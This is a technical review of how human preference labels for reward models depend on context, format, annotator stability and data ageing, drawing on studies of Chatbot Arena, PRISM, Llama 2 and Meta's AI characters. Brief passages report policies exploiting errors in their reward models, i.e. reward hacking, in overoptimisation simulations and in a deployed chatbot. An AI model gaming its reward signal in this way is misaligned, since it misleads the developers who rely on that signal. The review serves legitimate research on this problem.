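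Pooling can create an apparent menu effect even if every choice obeys Luce's axiom. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half about poetry, and S and its relative are equally good at coding and equally poor at poetry. Against T alone, S wins 80% of the coding prompts and 20% of the poetry prompts, so S and T are even overall. Adding the relative splits the coding wins between two strong answers, while T keeps most of its poetry wins. Luce's formula then gives S 31% of all choices and T 39%. The odds of choosing T over S rise from even to about 1.3 to 1, although the menu influenced no judge. In the experiment, related models tended to do well on the same prompts, so this probably explains part of the pooled result.

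In two other tests, a machine made the choices. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a model called Jev chose labels for short texts, such as messages from bank customers. Every added option changed the odds. Adding an option that resembled a wrong label lowered that label's probability, as the similarity effect predicts and contrary to the attraction effect.

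Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank three answers and then replaced one answer. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the replaced answer's position in the list. They don't report how often the order reverses when the models rank the same three answers again, so some of these reversals could be noise.

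These results matter for datasets in which annotators rank several answers at once, as they did for InstructGPT. A developer who splits such a ranking into pairs treats each pair as a separate comparison, even though the annotator saw the other answers too.

### People rating several answers at once

PRISM is a dataset in which 1,396 people wrote prompts and rated up to four answers on the same screen, using a slider from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues adjusted the ratings for each model's average and spread, then checked whether ratings of answers from related models were correlated. The correlation was 0.50 for versions of the same model, 0.27 for sizes of the same model and 0.33 for other models from the same lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. Their derivation assumes this kind of shared noise, which is present in these human ratings.

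The effect on people's choices is less clear. When another version of the same model was also on the screen, the log-odds of choosing an outsider rose by 0.17, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.39. The shifts were close to zero for different sizes of the same model and for other models from the same lab. Only Claude 2.0 and 2.1 showed a clear similarity effect (0.40), and PRISM has just two version pairs.

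Preference data for reward models often pair two answers sampled from the same model, which are even more alike than answers from two versions of a model. Bakshi and colleagues looked for extra decisiveness in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries that OpenAI researchers released in 2020, but they call the test inconclusive. For two summaries from one model, k was 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24). However, it was only 1.02 in the training portion of the data, and it fell as summaries became more alike, the opposite of the Arena pattern.

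It is uncertain whether reward models share Arena's problem. An Arena score averages a model's performance over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Since the menu effect shrank when the comparison was between answers to the same prompt, the effect on reward models may be smaller than Arena's multipliers suggest.

Differences between voters could also produce the Arena result. Suppose half of all voters like chatty answers and half dislike them. Votes between a chatty model and a terse one will be nearly even, whatever their quality, while votes between two chatty models will depend mostly on quality. This pattern would appear even if no voter judged similar answers more sharply than different ones. Bakshi and colleagues can't separate this explanation from an effect of similarity on individual votes.

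Even a single chooser can behave as if it had a mixture of rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven language models to make repeated pairwise choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Some of the choices formed cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Independent noise around a single ranking could not explain the pattern of these inconsistencies.

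A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking, although one ranking was enough for some combinations of model and task. If human annotators vary in the same way, a reward model that gives each answer one score averages over their rankings, and its scores depend on both the annotators and the answers in the pool.

### Ratings or choices

If annotators reported the same underlying quality in every format, their ratings and choices should agree. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 items from HH-RLHF, each a conversation with two possible replies. In one session, the students rated single replies from 1 to 5. In another, they chose between the two replies, or said that neither was better, and rated the strength of their preference. The same two students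 labelled each item in both formats.

Neither ratings nor preferences produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences. Two students made the same choice on 59% of items when they compared the replies directly, and on 54% when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out the choice from the students' ratings.

The same student's judgments in the two formats matched on only 60% of items, so changing the format reduced agreement about as much as changing the person. Most of the mismatches involved a "no preference" in one format, while the preference reversed on about 12% of items. The items on which students disagreed strongly also differed between formats, with an overlap score of 0.25.

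Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things. But students might also have changed their minds if they had repeated the same format, and the study did not test this.

Someone rating a single answer may judge it against the rest of the pool, so the wider pool should affect absolute ratings more than pairwise choices, which should depend more on the other answer in the pair.

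Tripathi and colleagues found that the other answer in a pair can draw a judge's attention to the wrong features, at least when the judge is a language model. They recorded which answer each judge preferred in pairs from the benchmark MT-Bench, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. Pairwise choices flipped in about 35% of cases. When the judges scored each answer separately on a seven-point scale, the ranking flipped in about 9%.

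Part of this difference comes from how readily each format allows ties. In another test, both answers followed all the instructions they were meant to be judged on. The judges gave the two answers the same absolute score 85% to 93% of the time, but in pairwise comparisons they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time and otherwise chose based on style.

Although many of the absolute scores were identical, they still reliably identified the better answer when one answer broke an instruction and sounded assertive. Pairwise choices became much less accurate in those cases.

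The judges were open-weight language models from 2024, and people may respond differently to assertive prose. The judges also checked whether responses followed simple formatting rules, which provide a clear standard for absolute scores. "Helpfulness" has no such standard, so human ratings of it are more likely to depend on which other responses are being rated.

### Are the labels preferences at all?

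Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no prior preferences that a pool of responses could shift. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and give different answers when asked again. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether labels are stable before deciding how to aggregate them.

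They looked for unstable ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical material twice, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed 57% of 44 inconsistent cases with exactly the same prompt and answer as non-attitudes, meaning that the content gave no basis for a preference. These cases were selected for being inconsistent, so the 57% figure doesn't apply to annotations in general.

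Some of these inconsistencies may be due to the other answers shown. PRISM participants rated opening answers alongside up to three others, so a polite greeting could have looked excellent next to a refusal and dull next to a warmer greeting. A person with perfectly stable tastes might then give the same greeting 100 in one set and 10 in another. Comparing repeats that had similar alternatives with repeats that had different ones would help separate unstable preferences from the effects of range and rank.

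In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. It provides 673 comparisons from 100 annotators across seven pairs of similar prompts, but four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. For the three equivalent pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated two descriptions of the same method for sabotaging a nuclear reactor, giving one 100 and the other 0. Because participants rated prompts rather than AI answers, these results concern the stability of harm judgments more than preferences between answers.

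Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is a bias rather than random noise. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce the same correlation. The reversals show that a developer's choice of which annotators to keep can change the majority verdict, but they don't show that the consistent annotators are right.

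Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found other evidence of weak preferences by secretly swapping people's choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. On some trials, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. People failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many defended the rejected answer using details found only in it. This shows that people often lose track of their choice within moments, but not that they chose at random, since someone can compare two unfamiliar texts carefully and then forget which was which.

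Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their argument is strongest for value-laden questions and for answers that are hard to tell apart. A pool with a narrow quality range has more pairs without an obvious winner, so fewer labels are stable even if no rater's standard changes.

Labeling errors also harm reward models more when the two answers have similar scores. Wu reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs in HH-RLHF before training reward models on the dataset. Reversing labels on the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the models' ability to separate good answers from bad, while reversing labels on those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

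## Records from model training: how preference data age as models improve

If better models write answers that are harder to tell apart, the preference labels that developers collect should change from month to month. Meta has published records of such labels for two of its chatbots. These labels are more relevant than ratings of voices or dots because they are human judgments of AI answers, but Meta did not collect them as an experiment. The models, the prompts and sometimes the annotators changed at the same time, and only simulations have held the standard of judgment fixed.

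### Fourteen weeks of labels for Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained an early open chatbot on more than a million human comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model and picked the better one. They also rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. It gathered new comparisons with the latest chatbot before each round of training to keep the reward model accurate on current answers.

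Over the 14 weeks, the share of "significantly better" labels fell and the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply. According to Touvron and colleagues, this happened because annotators increasingly had to choose between two equally good answers.

Reward models struggle with such pairs too. The table gives their accuracy on comparisons that Meta held out from every batch.

| Strength rating | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
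| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models barely beat chance on the closest pairs. Annotators also agreed with each other less on similar answers, which means some of the apparent errors are label noise.

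A change in the mix of pairs can therefore make a reward model look worse when it isn't. Suppose the four strength ratings, from strongest to weakest, make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an early batch. With the helpfulness accuracies in the table, the model gets 70% of the batch right. If the shares later reverse to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it gets 62% right, although it is as accurate as before on every kind of pair. (These shares are invented.)

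### Did annotators stretch the scale?

The large fall in the share of strong labels also suggests that strength ratings depend partly on the absolute size of the gap between responses. If range-equalizing bias were complete, annotators would have used the whole strength scale every week, calling the week's largest gap "significantly better" however small it was. Range-frequency theory likewise predicts that the shares would stay level, because halving every gap in a pool changes neither a gap's place in the range nor its rank.

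The size of that part is unknown. Annotators who stretched the scale halfway would also have given fewer strong labels over time, but the decline would have been slower. Meta would have needed an independent measure of the quality gaps to measure the stretching.

A purely relative scale could also produce the decline if annotators had long memories. Someone who compares each gap with every gap since the first week will give fewer strong labels as the gaps narrow. This explanation fits people who joined late less well. Meta kept adding annotators as the batches grew, and the last four batches contain 55% of all the comparisons. Newcomers who judged only by what they had seen should have used the whole scale, which would have slowed the decline. Touvron and colleagues don't report labels by when annotators started, so readers can't check this directly.

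The prediction of level shares also assumes that all gaps shrink in proportion. If the chatbot instead became usually good but still failed badly on occasion, a few huge gaps would remain. Most of the others would look small by comparison, even to an annotator who judged every gap by its place in the range.

Several other things changed over the 14 weeks:

- Meta asked annotators to start with relatively simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. The weakest label covers both "negligibly better" and "unsure", and a hard prompt can leave an annotator unsure about two answers that differ a lot.
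- The text became longer. The average example grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,008, and the average answer from 159 to 259.
- Annotators became more familiar with the task.

Meta says it also deliberately collected more conversations with several turns. But the average number of turns hardly changed, from 4.4 in the first batch to 4.3 in the last, so this probably matters less than length.

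With so many changes, the record can't show how much of the decline came from better answers. Still, the decline is hard to reconcile with complete stretching, because none of these changes would obviously cancel a tendency to use the whole scale. The decline also affected training. Meta used the strength ratings to set margins, so the later batches required smaller score gaps on average.

Meta also checked its reward scores against absolute ratings. Three annotators rated each answer in a separate test set on a seven-point scale, and the average reward score rose with the rating. So a reward model trained on pairs can rank single answers in roughly the same order as people do. The check didn't test whether the same people would still give an answer a 5 after a year of using better chatbots.

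### Old reward models on new batches

Touvron and colleagues combined the test comparisons from all their batches, so their figures don't show how accurate an early reward model is on later answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this for another Meta product, the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper appeared in March 2026, but its batches date from September to December 2024.

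Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies. In the static format, they read an existing conversation and judged only the last reply. In the interactive format, they chatted with the character and judged its replies at every turn.

Each reward model in the table was trained on all data up to and including its month. The figures are the models' accuracy on static comparisons, where 0.5 is chance.

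| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model lost 15 percentage points on a batch dated only 25 days later. It did even worse on interactive comparisons, falling from 0.608 on its own batch to between 0.500 and 0.513 on later ones. The December model scored between 0.735 and 0.754 on all four static batches and between 0.631 and 0.669 on the interactive ones.

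The December model did slightly better on its own batch than the September model had done on September's, so harder pairs can't easily explain the September model's losses. If the December replies had simply been closer in quality, the December model should have done poorly on them as well. People's choices in December were still predictable, but not from what the September model had learned.

The September model's accuracy dropped at once and then stayed about the same for two months, whereas a steadily improving chatbot should cause a steady decline. Perhaps the batches differed in other ways, such as the topics people chatted about or the mix of models that wrote the replies.

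### Would changed standards have shown up?

Accuracy on the September batch rose from 0.725 to 0.742 as Meta added newer labels, which is evidence against widespread contradictions between the old labels and the new. Suppose that by December annotators would have reversed 10% of their September choices, and that the December model had learned only the new standard. A model that otherwise agreed with 74% of the September labels would then have lost about 5 percentage points on that batch, because it would get wrong the reversed pairs it used to get right, and vice versa: 0.10 × (0.74 − 0.26) = 0.048.

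This evidence is limited because the December model also learned from September's labels, so it could have kept the old standard for old replies. A reward model with 70 billion parameters can probably recognise an earlier chatbot's style and learn a separate rule for it. The benefit of having more data could also hide a small change in standards. And accuracy on pairwise choices can't show whether annotators became stricter with every reply, since that would leave their choices unchanged.

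The table also doesn't show why accuracy was poor on later batches. Between September and December, Meta drew prompts from new user conversations and replies from updated models. The annotators' standards may have changed too, and each of these changes could lower an old model's accuracy. Separating their effects would have required annotators in December to judge September's pairs.

Nie and colleagues say the batches were compatible because they changed the guidelines as little as possible. They did change some of the questions for annotators as they added features such as image generation or found new failures. They also adjusted the guidelines and the mix of data for versions 13 to 15 because version 12 used too many emojis. A reply full of emojis could then get a worse label than before because the guidelines had changed, regardless of which other replies the annotator had seen. They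 don't report how much this changed the labels.

### Noisy labels can look like ageing

The same project shows how much measured accuracy depends on agreement between annotators. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample from user conversations. They then trained reward models on three versions of the labels and tested each model in two ways. The table shows the results for reward models that score one reply at a time.

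| Training labels | Accuracy on one random label per pair | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of these labels (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training made almost no difference when measured with single labels, but it added about 4 points on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Noisy labels were good enough for training, even though they were nearly useless for measuring progress.

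A simple model shows why. If a reward model picks the truly better answer with probability a, and a label is correct with probability q, the two agree with probability

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

A reward model that is right 80% of the time scores 74% against labels that are 90% reliable, but only 62% against labels that are 70% reliable. Labels probably become less reliable as the compared answers get closer in quality, so measured accuracy can fall by 12 points while the reward model and the annotators' standards stay the same.

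The agreement test is also a reason for caution about the batch table. In that test, training improved accuracy on single labels by at most 1.2 points, and by 2.4 points for a second kind of reward model that reads both replies together. In the batch table, adding December's labels raised static accuracy on December's batch by 12 points. The batch table's labels may have been more reliable. But Nie and colleagues don't explain how they separated training comparisons from test comparisons for that table. If some conversations appeared in both, the models' accuracy on their own batches would be too high, and the ageing would look worse than it was.

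Reward scores can mislead in a similar way. Touvron and colleagues found that scores fell from one Llama 2 batch to the next and took this as a sign that the prompts had become harder. Nie and colleagues found average scores unreliable for comparing prompts because longer conversations got systematically lower scores. Llama 2's later examples were also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

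### Fresh data when the standard stays fixed

Early experiments suggested that it helps to keep collecting human comparisons as the policy changes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained one policy to summarise Reddit posts using a reward model based only on labels for the original model's summaries. For another policy, they kept collecting labels on its latest summaries and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. People preferred the second policy's summaries 71% of the time.

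Fresh labels didn't help with simpler tasks. When the policy continued a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, people liked the versions trained with and without fresh labels about equally. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data. How fast preference data age may therefore depend on how much the reward model still has to learn about the task.

Nie and colleagues found that fresh prompts help too. They trained two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a test with live users, the first copy increased use per active user by 10.6% relative to the second. The comparison changed the prompts and not the preference labels, so a change in annotators' standards is an unlikely explanation. (More use doesn't necessarily mean better replies.)

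The reward model scored replies from version 12 of the chatbot above the previous version's in 70.7% of user conversations, but use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, people's standards could still have changed as the summaries improved. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports simulations in which a fixed reward model of 7 billion parameters, rather than human annotators, supplied every label. This model scores each answer separately, so the other answers in the pool can't influence its scores. If fresh data help in these simulations, changed standards can't be the reason.

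Each simulation had four rounds. In every round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the fixed model labelled the pairs, and Wolf and colleagues trained a new, much smaller reward model and then a new policy. They compared three ways of using the labels:

- Latest: train only on the current round.
- Concatenated: train on all rounds so far.
- Sampled: draw from all rounds, but keep the total the same size as one round.

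By the fourth round, all three beat a single round of training. After one round, a policy that moved far from its starting point got negative scores from the fixed model, a sign that it was exploiting errors in its own reward model. After four rounds, the scores stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds.

Concatenated data worked best, but by the fourth round they contained four times as many comparisons as the latest data. At equal size, the sampled data were only slightly better than the latest data. Old labels were therefore still useful, mostly as additional evidence. The result could differ with human annotators, because some old labels might follow a standard that people no longer hold.

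Wolf and colleagues connect this process to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. A reward model influences which answers the chatbot learns to write, and is then used to score those answers. The reward model is stable if retraining it on those answers produces the same model. A known theorem guarantees that repeated retraining will converge on a stable model under certain conditions, including that small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the answers. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can lead the chatbot to write very differently. Preference data may therefore never stop ageing, even if the labeller's standard never changes.

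### Reweighting old labels

More labels of the same kind don't necessarily solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model trained on an old policy's answers can remain wrong about a new policy's answers even with unlimited data. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in the dataset, which may be a poor one for other answers.

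Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and a reward model can only fit a straight line relating length to quality. If nearly all the old answers have 50 to 250 words, it learns that longer is better, however many labels it is trained on. A chatbot trained with this reward model then learns to write answers of 350 to 500 words, where people prefer the shorter one, so the reward model gets every comparison between them wrong.

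Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, prove a related bound for fixed preferences. The error on new material is at most the error on old material plus a term that grows with the distance between the old and new material.

Ackermann and colleagues propose to keep the old labels but give more weight to pairs that the new policy would be likely to write. If π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the two policies assign to an answer, the weight of a pair is

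w = [π_new(chosen) × π_new(rejected)] / [π_old(chosen) × π_old(rejected)].

If the new policy is three times as likely to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times. In the example about length, the few old answers over 300 words would gain influence, and the line would start to slope downwards.

The full ratio also contains the probability that people prefer the chosen answer, once for the old policy and once for the new. The method assumes that people judge by the same standard in both cases, so these two terms cancel. Suppose instead that people used to choose A over B 80% of the time and now choose each half the time. The terms would no longer cancel, and the old labels for A would need an extra weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and those for B 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Nobody can calculate these weights from the old labels alone, so reweighting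 can correct for distribution shift but not for judgment shift.

Even with a fixed standard, old data become less useful as the policy moves away from them. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted reward model approaches the best possible one for the new answers as the number of labels N grows. Part of their error bound is proportional to W/√N, where W is the largest weight, so if W doubles, keeping that part the same requires four times as many labels.

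They tested the method with a fixed reward model in place of annotators, and retrained the policy's own reward model once or twice without new labels. With a small language model, Pythia 1B, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% under standard training to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. Gains on chatbot prompts were smaller, for example from 66.1% to 69.5% with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

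Reweighting may not explain most of the improvement, though. Extreme weights make training unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. After that change, a pair that the new policy is a million times less likely to write than the old one still has a weight of about 0.99. Ratios for whole answers can be far more extreme, but the weights remain much closer together than the theory requires.

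The method also penalizes distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the full method's improvement therefore came without reweighting.

The method also requires the old model's probability for each answer in the dataset. A company that keeps its old models can compute these probabilities, but they are usually unavailable for public datasets with answers from other companies' closed models.

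The theory and Wolf and colleagues' simulations differ on whether old labels help because they assume different amounts of new data. The theory assumes unlimited new labels, so old ones can only pull the reward model away from the best fit for current answers. In the simulations, which added 1,000 new comparisons per round, the benefit of the extra evidence outweighed the error it introduced. If adding old labels makes a reward model worse on current answers, the cause could be the model's limited capacity, so the result doesn't prove that people's standards have changed.

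### Three causes of ageing

Preference data can age for three reasons, which may operate together.

| Cause | Trace it leaves | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different answers: the chatbot now writes answers unlike the labelled ones | An old reward model does badly on new batches. Adding new labels fixes this without lowering accuracy on old batches. | The simulations by Wolf and colleagues and Ackermann and colleagues, where standards were fixed. The batches of Nie and colleagues fit this pattern but don't rule out some change in standards. |
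| Harder pairs: the two answers are closer in quality | Annotators give fewer strong labels and agree less. Even a reward model trained on the newest labels becomes less accurate. | The strength ratings of Touvron and colleagues, although harder prompts and new annotators may have contributed. Accuracy on the newest batch did not fall in the data of Nie and colleagues. |
| Changed standards: people would now label the same pair differently | New labels lower accuracy on old batches, and people who relabel old pairs disagree with the original labels more than repeated labelling at the time would have done. | No clear case in these records. Nie and colleagues changed their guidelines on purpose but report no relabelling of old pairs. |

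## Mixing datasets: what reward models can and cannot recover

Developers seldom discard old preference data, so they train many reward models on several pools at once. Meta's December model for its AI characters, for instance, was also trained on every earlier batch. Whether a score from such a model means the same thing for every pool depends partly on the type of label. Pairwise choices contain no absolute level, and the level in absolute ratings may differ from pool to pool.

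### Why comparisons leave the zero point free

Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A beats B depends only on r(x, A) − r(x, B). Now choose any number c(x) for each prompt and add it to the scores of all answers to that prompt:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gap between two answers, so every win probability and the loss on every label stay the same. The old and new scores therefore fit any set of comparisons equally well, however large. The constant can also differ between prompts. A developer could add 5 to all scores for poems and subtract 40 from all scores for chemistry questions, and no comparison of two answers to the same prompt would reveal the change.

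A reward model's raw scores can look odd. The best model that Wang and colleagues trained for HelpSteer2-Preference gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, and an answer that scored −15 was about equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Zhao therefore advises developers to evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effect on the chatbot, and not to read the raw score as a measure of value.

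Human comparisons determine the size of the quality gap between two responses, but only relative to how consistently the people comparing them choose the better one, which may differ between datasets.

### What can link two pools

When all the answers respond to the same prompt, one shared answer can determine the offset between two pools. In the earlier example, answer A scored 1.5 in the weak pool and −1.5 in the strong one. Adding 3 to every strong-pool score makes the two scores for A agree. The best answer in the strong pool then moves from 1.5 to 4.5, which correctly puts it 3 points above A. A second shared answer would also let the developer check the scale, because the gap between the two shared answers should be equal in both pools.

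Direct comparisons between the pools also work, provided they aren't too one-sided. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), the model determines scores up to one additive constant. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from preference strength, adds that for a fixed set of items, the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected. This means that for any split of the answers into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. If the 2026 answers beat the 2022 answers every time, the data put no upper limit on the gap between them. With a true gap of 6 points, the weaker answer wins only about once in 400 comparisons, so a developer would do better to include answers of intermediate quality.

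Raters hardly ever compare answers to different prompts, so scores on different prompts are linked only by the reward model's own generalisation. The same network scores every prompt, so if it has learned from thousands of pairs to deduct 2 points for a factual error, it will probably deduct about 2 points on a new prompt too. But this generalisation is about the gaps between scores for the same prompt. Suppose the score includes a separate term for chemistry prompts. Both scores in a chemistry pair include that term, so it cancels, and the labels provide no reason to change it during training. How high chemistry scores are relative to poetry scores is then a by-product of how the network started out and what else it learned.

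### Mixing ratings

A reward model trained on absolute ratings seems to avoid the problem, since it predicts a number on a scale with a defined top and bottom. Wang and colleagues recommend such models for filtering training data by a fixed threshold, which they say Bradley-Terry scores don't allow. A fixed threshold works as long as raters in every pool mean the same thing by a rating of 4.

Range-frequency theory predicts that they won't. The table shows its predicted ratings for the weak and strong pools introduced with the theory, with range and rank weighted equally.

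| True quality | Rating in the weak pool | Rating in the strong pool | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 30 | 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| 50 | 3.00 | – | 3.00 |
| 60 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 65 | – | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 70 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| 80 | – | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 90 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A reward model that reproduces these labels ranks the weak-pool answer of quality 70 (4.00) above the strong-pool answer of quality 80 (3.83). It can do this whenever answers from the two pools look different, as answers from different generations of chatbot usually do.

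A model that scored answers only by quality would average the two ratings at quality 70 and so rank 70 and 80 correctly, but it would still give 3.00 to an answer of quality 50 and 1.00 to one of quality 60. Requiring that scores never fall as quality rises helps little, because the best fit by squared error then gives the same score, 1.96, to every answer of quality 30 to 65.

Nobody has measured how far ratings of chatbot answers follow the theory. If pool effects are weaker than it predicts, there will be fewer reversals. In the example, the ratings within each pool are in the right order, so a developer could remove every reversal by turning each pool's ratings into choices, but this would also remove the offset.

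Even within a single dataset, a reward model trained on preferences derived from ratings does worse than one trained on direct preferences. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score, Wang and colleagues' model trained on direct preferences scored 93.7. The same recipe with preferences derived from ratings averaged 92.9 across the benchmark's four categories.

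### Mixing choices

Two datasets can have the same preferred response in every pair but imply different gaps in quality. Suppose one response is better than another by 1 point of true quality. In the first dataset, that gap corresponds to log-odds of 1, so people choose the better response 73% of the time. People are twice as decisive in the second dataset, so the same gap corresponds to log-odds of 2 and they choose the better response 88% of the time.

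Mixing the two datasets in equal parts gives an overall win rate of (0.731 + 0.881) / 2 = 0.806, so the fitted gap is ln(0.806 / 0.194), or about 1.42. The model then predicts a win rate of 80.6% for both datasets, which is 7.5 points too high for the first and 7.5 points too low for the second.

Two common checks would miss this error. Accuracy is unaffected because the better answer has the higher score either way. Calibration on the mixed data looks perfect because the model predicts 81% and the better answer wins 81% of the time. The error shows up only when the developer checks calibration on each dataset separately.

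Even a reward model that passes that check may score the two datasets on different scales. A large model may recognise which dataset an answer resembles and learn to score the same difference in quality as a gap of 1 point in the first and 2 in the second. It would then be well calibrated on both, but a point would represent half as much quality in the second dataset as in the first.

Real datasets can differ in scale for several reasons. In Chatbot Arena, votes between versions of one model were about 1.37 times as decisive as votes between unrelated models. Careless labelling makes votes less decisive. If 30% of labels are wrong at random, an 88% win rate becomes 0.881 × 0.7 + 0.119 × 0.3 = 65%, and the log-odds gap shrinks from 2 to 0.63, although the order of the answers stays the same.

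Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed some of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30% of labels reversed, models trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, or on Chatbot Arena votes kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy. Models trained on HH-RLHF or SafeRLHF kept 79% to 94%. A model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of it would be right about 55% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. As the noise increased, the predicted win probabilities moved closer to 50%.

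Even before Shen and colleagues added noise, some datasets produced more confident reward models than others with the same number of training examples. The answers within a pair were also much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. Differences in scale therefore do occur in labels on AI answers, but the quality range of the answers may not be the only cause, because the datasets also vary in prompts, judges and chatbots.

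### Strength ratings and the margin loss

Strength ratings might seem to supply the missing information about scale. Llama 2's margin loss is one way to use them. For a chosen answer with score r_c and a rejected one with score r_r, the loss is

−log σ(r_c − r_r − m), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Wang and colleagues set the margin m to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

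The margin changes what a score gap means. Suppose 73 of 100 people choose A over B, and all 100 give their choice the same strength label. The table shows the score gap that minimises the loss and the win rate that the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula would give for that gap.

| Strength label | m | Fitted gap | Implied win rate | Actual win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not used | 0 | 1.00 | 73% | 73% |
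| Slightly better | 1 | 1.65 | 84% | 73% |
| Better | 2 | 2.56 | 93% | 73% |
| Much better | 3 | 3.54 | 97% | 73% |

Any pool effect on the strength labels therefore passes into the scores. In the earlier example, range-frequency theory predicted "slightly better" for a pair in the weak pool and "better" for the same pair in the strong pool. If the win rate were 73% in both pools, the model would learn a gap of 1.65 between the two answers from the weak pool and 2.56 from the strong pool.

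The same phrase can also cover different gaps. The widest gap is 80 points of quality in the weak pool and 30 in the strong pool, and the theory predicts "much better" for both. A model trained on the mixture has to leave the same margin for each. Real raters probably don't stretch the scale this completely, since strong labels became rarer in Llama 2's records as the chatbot improved.

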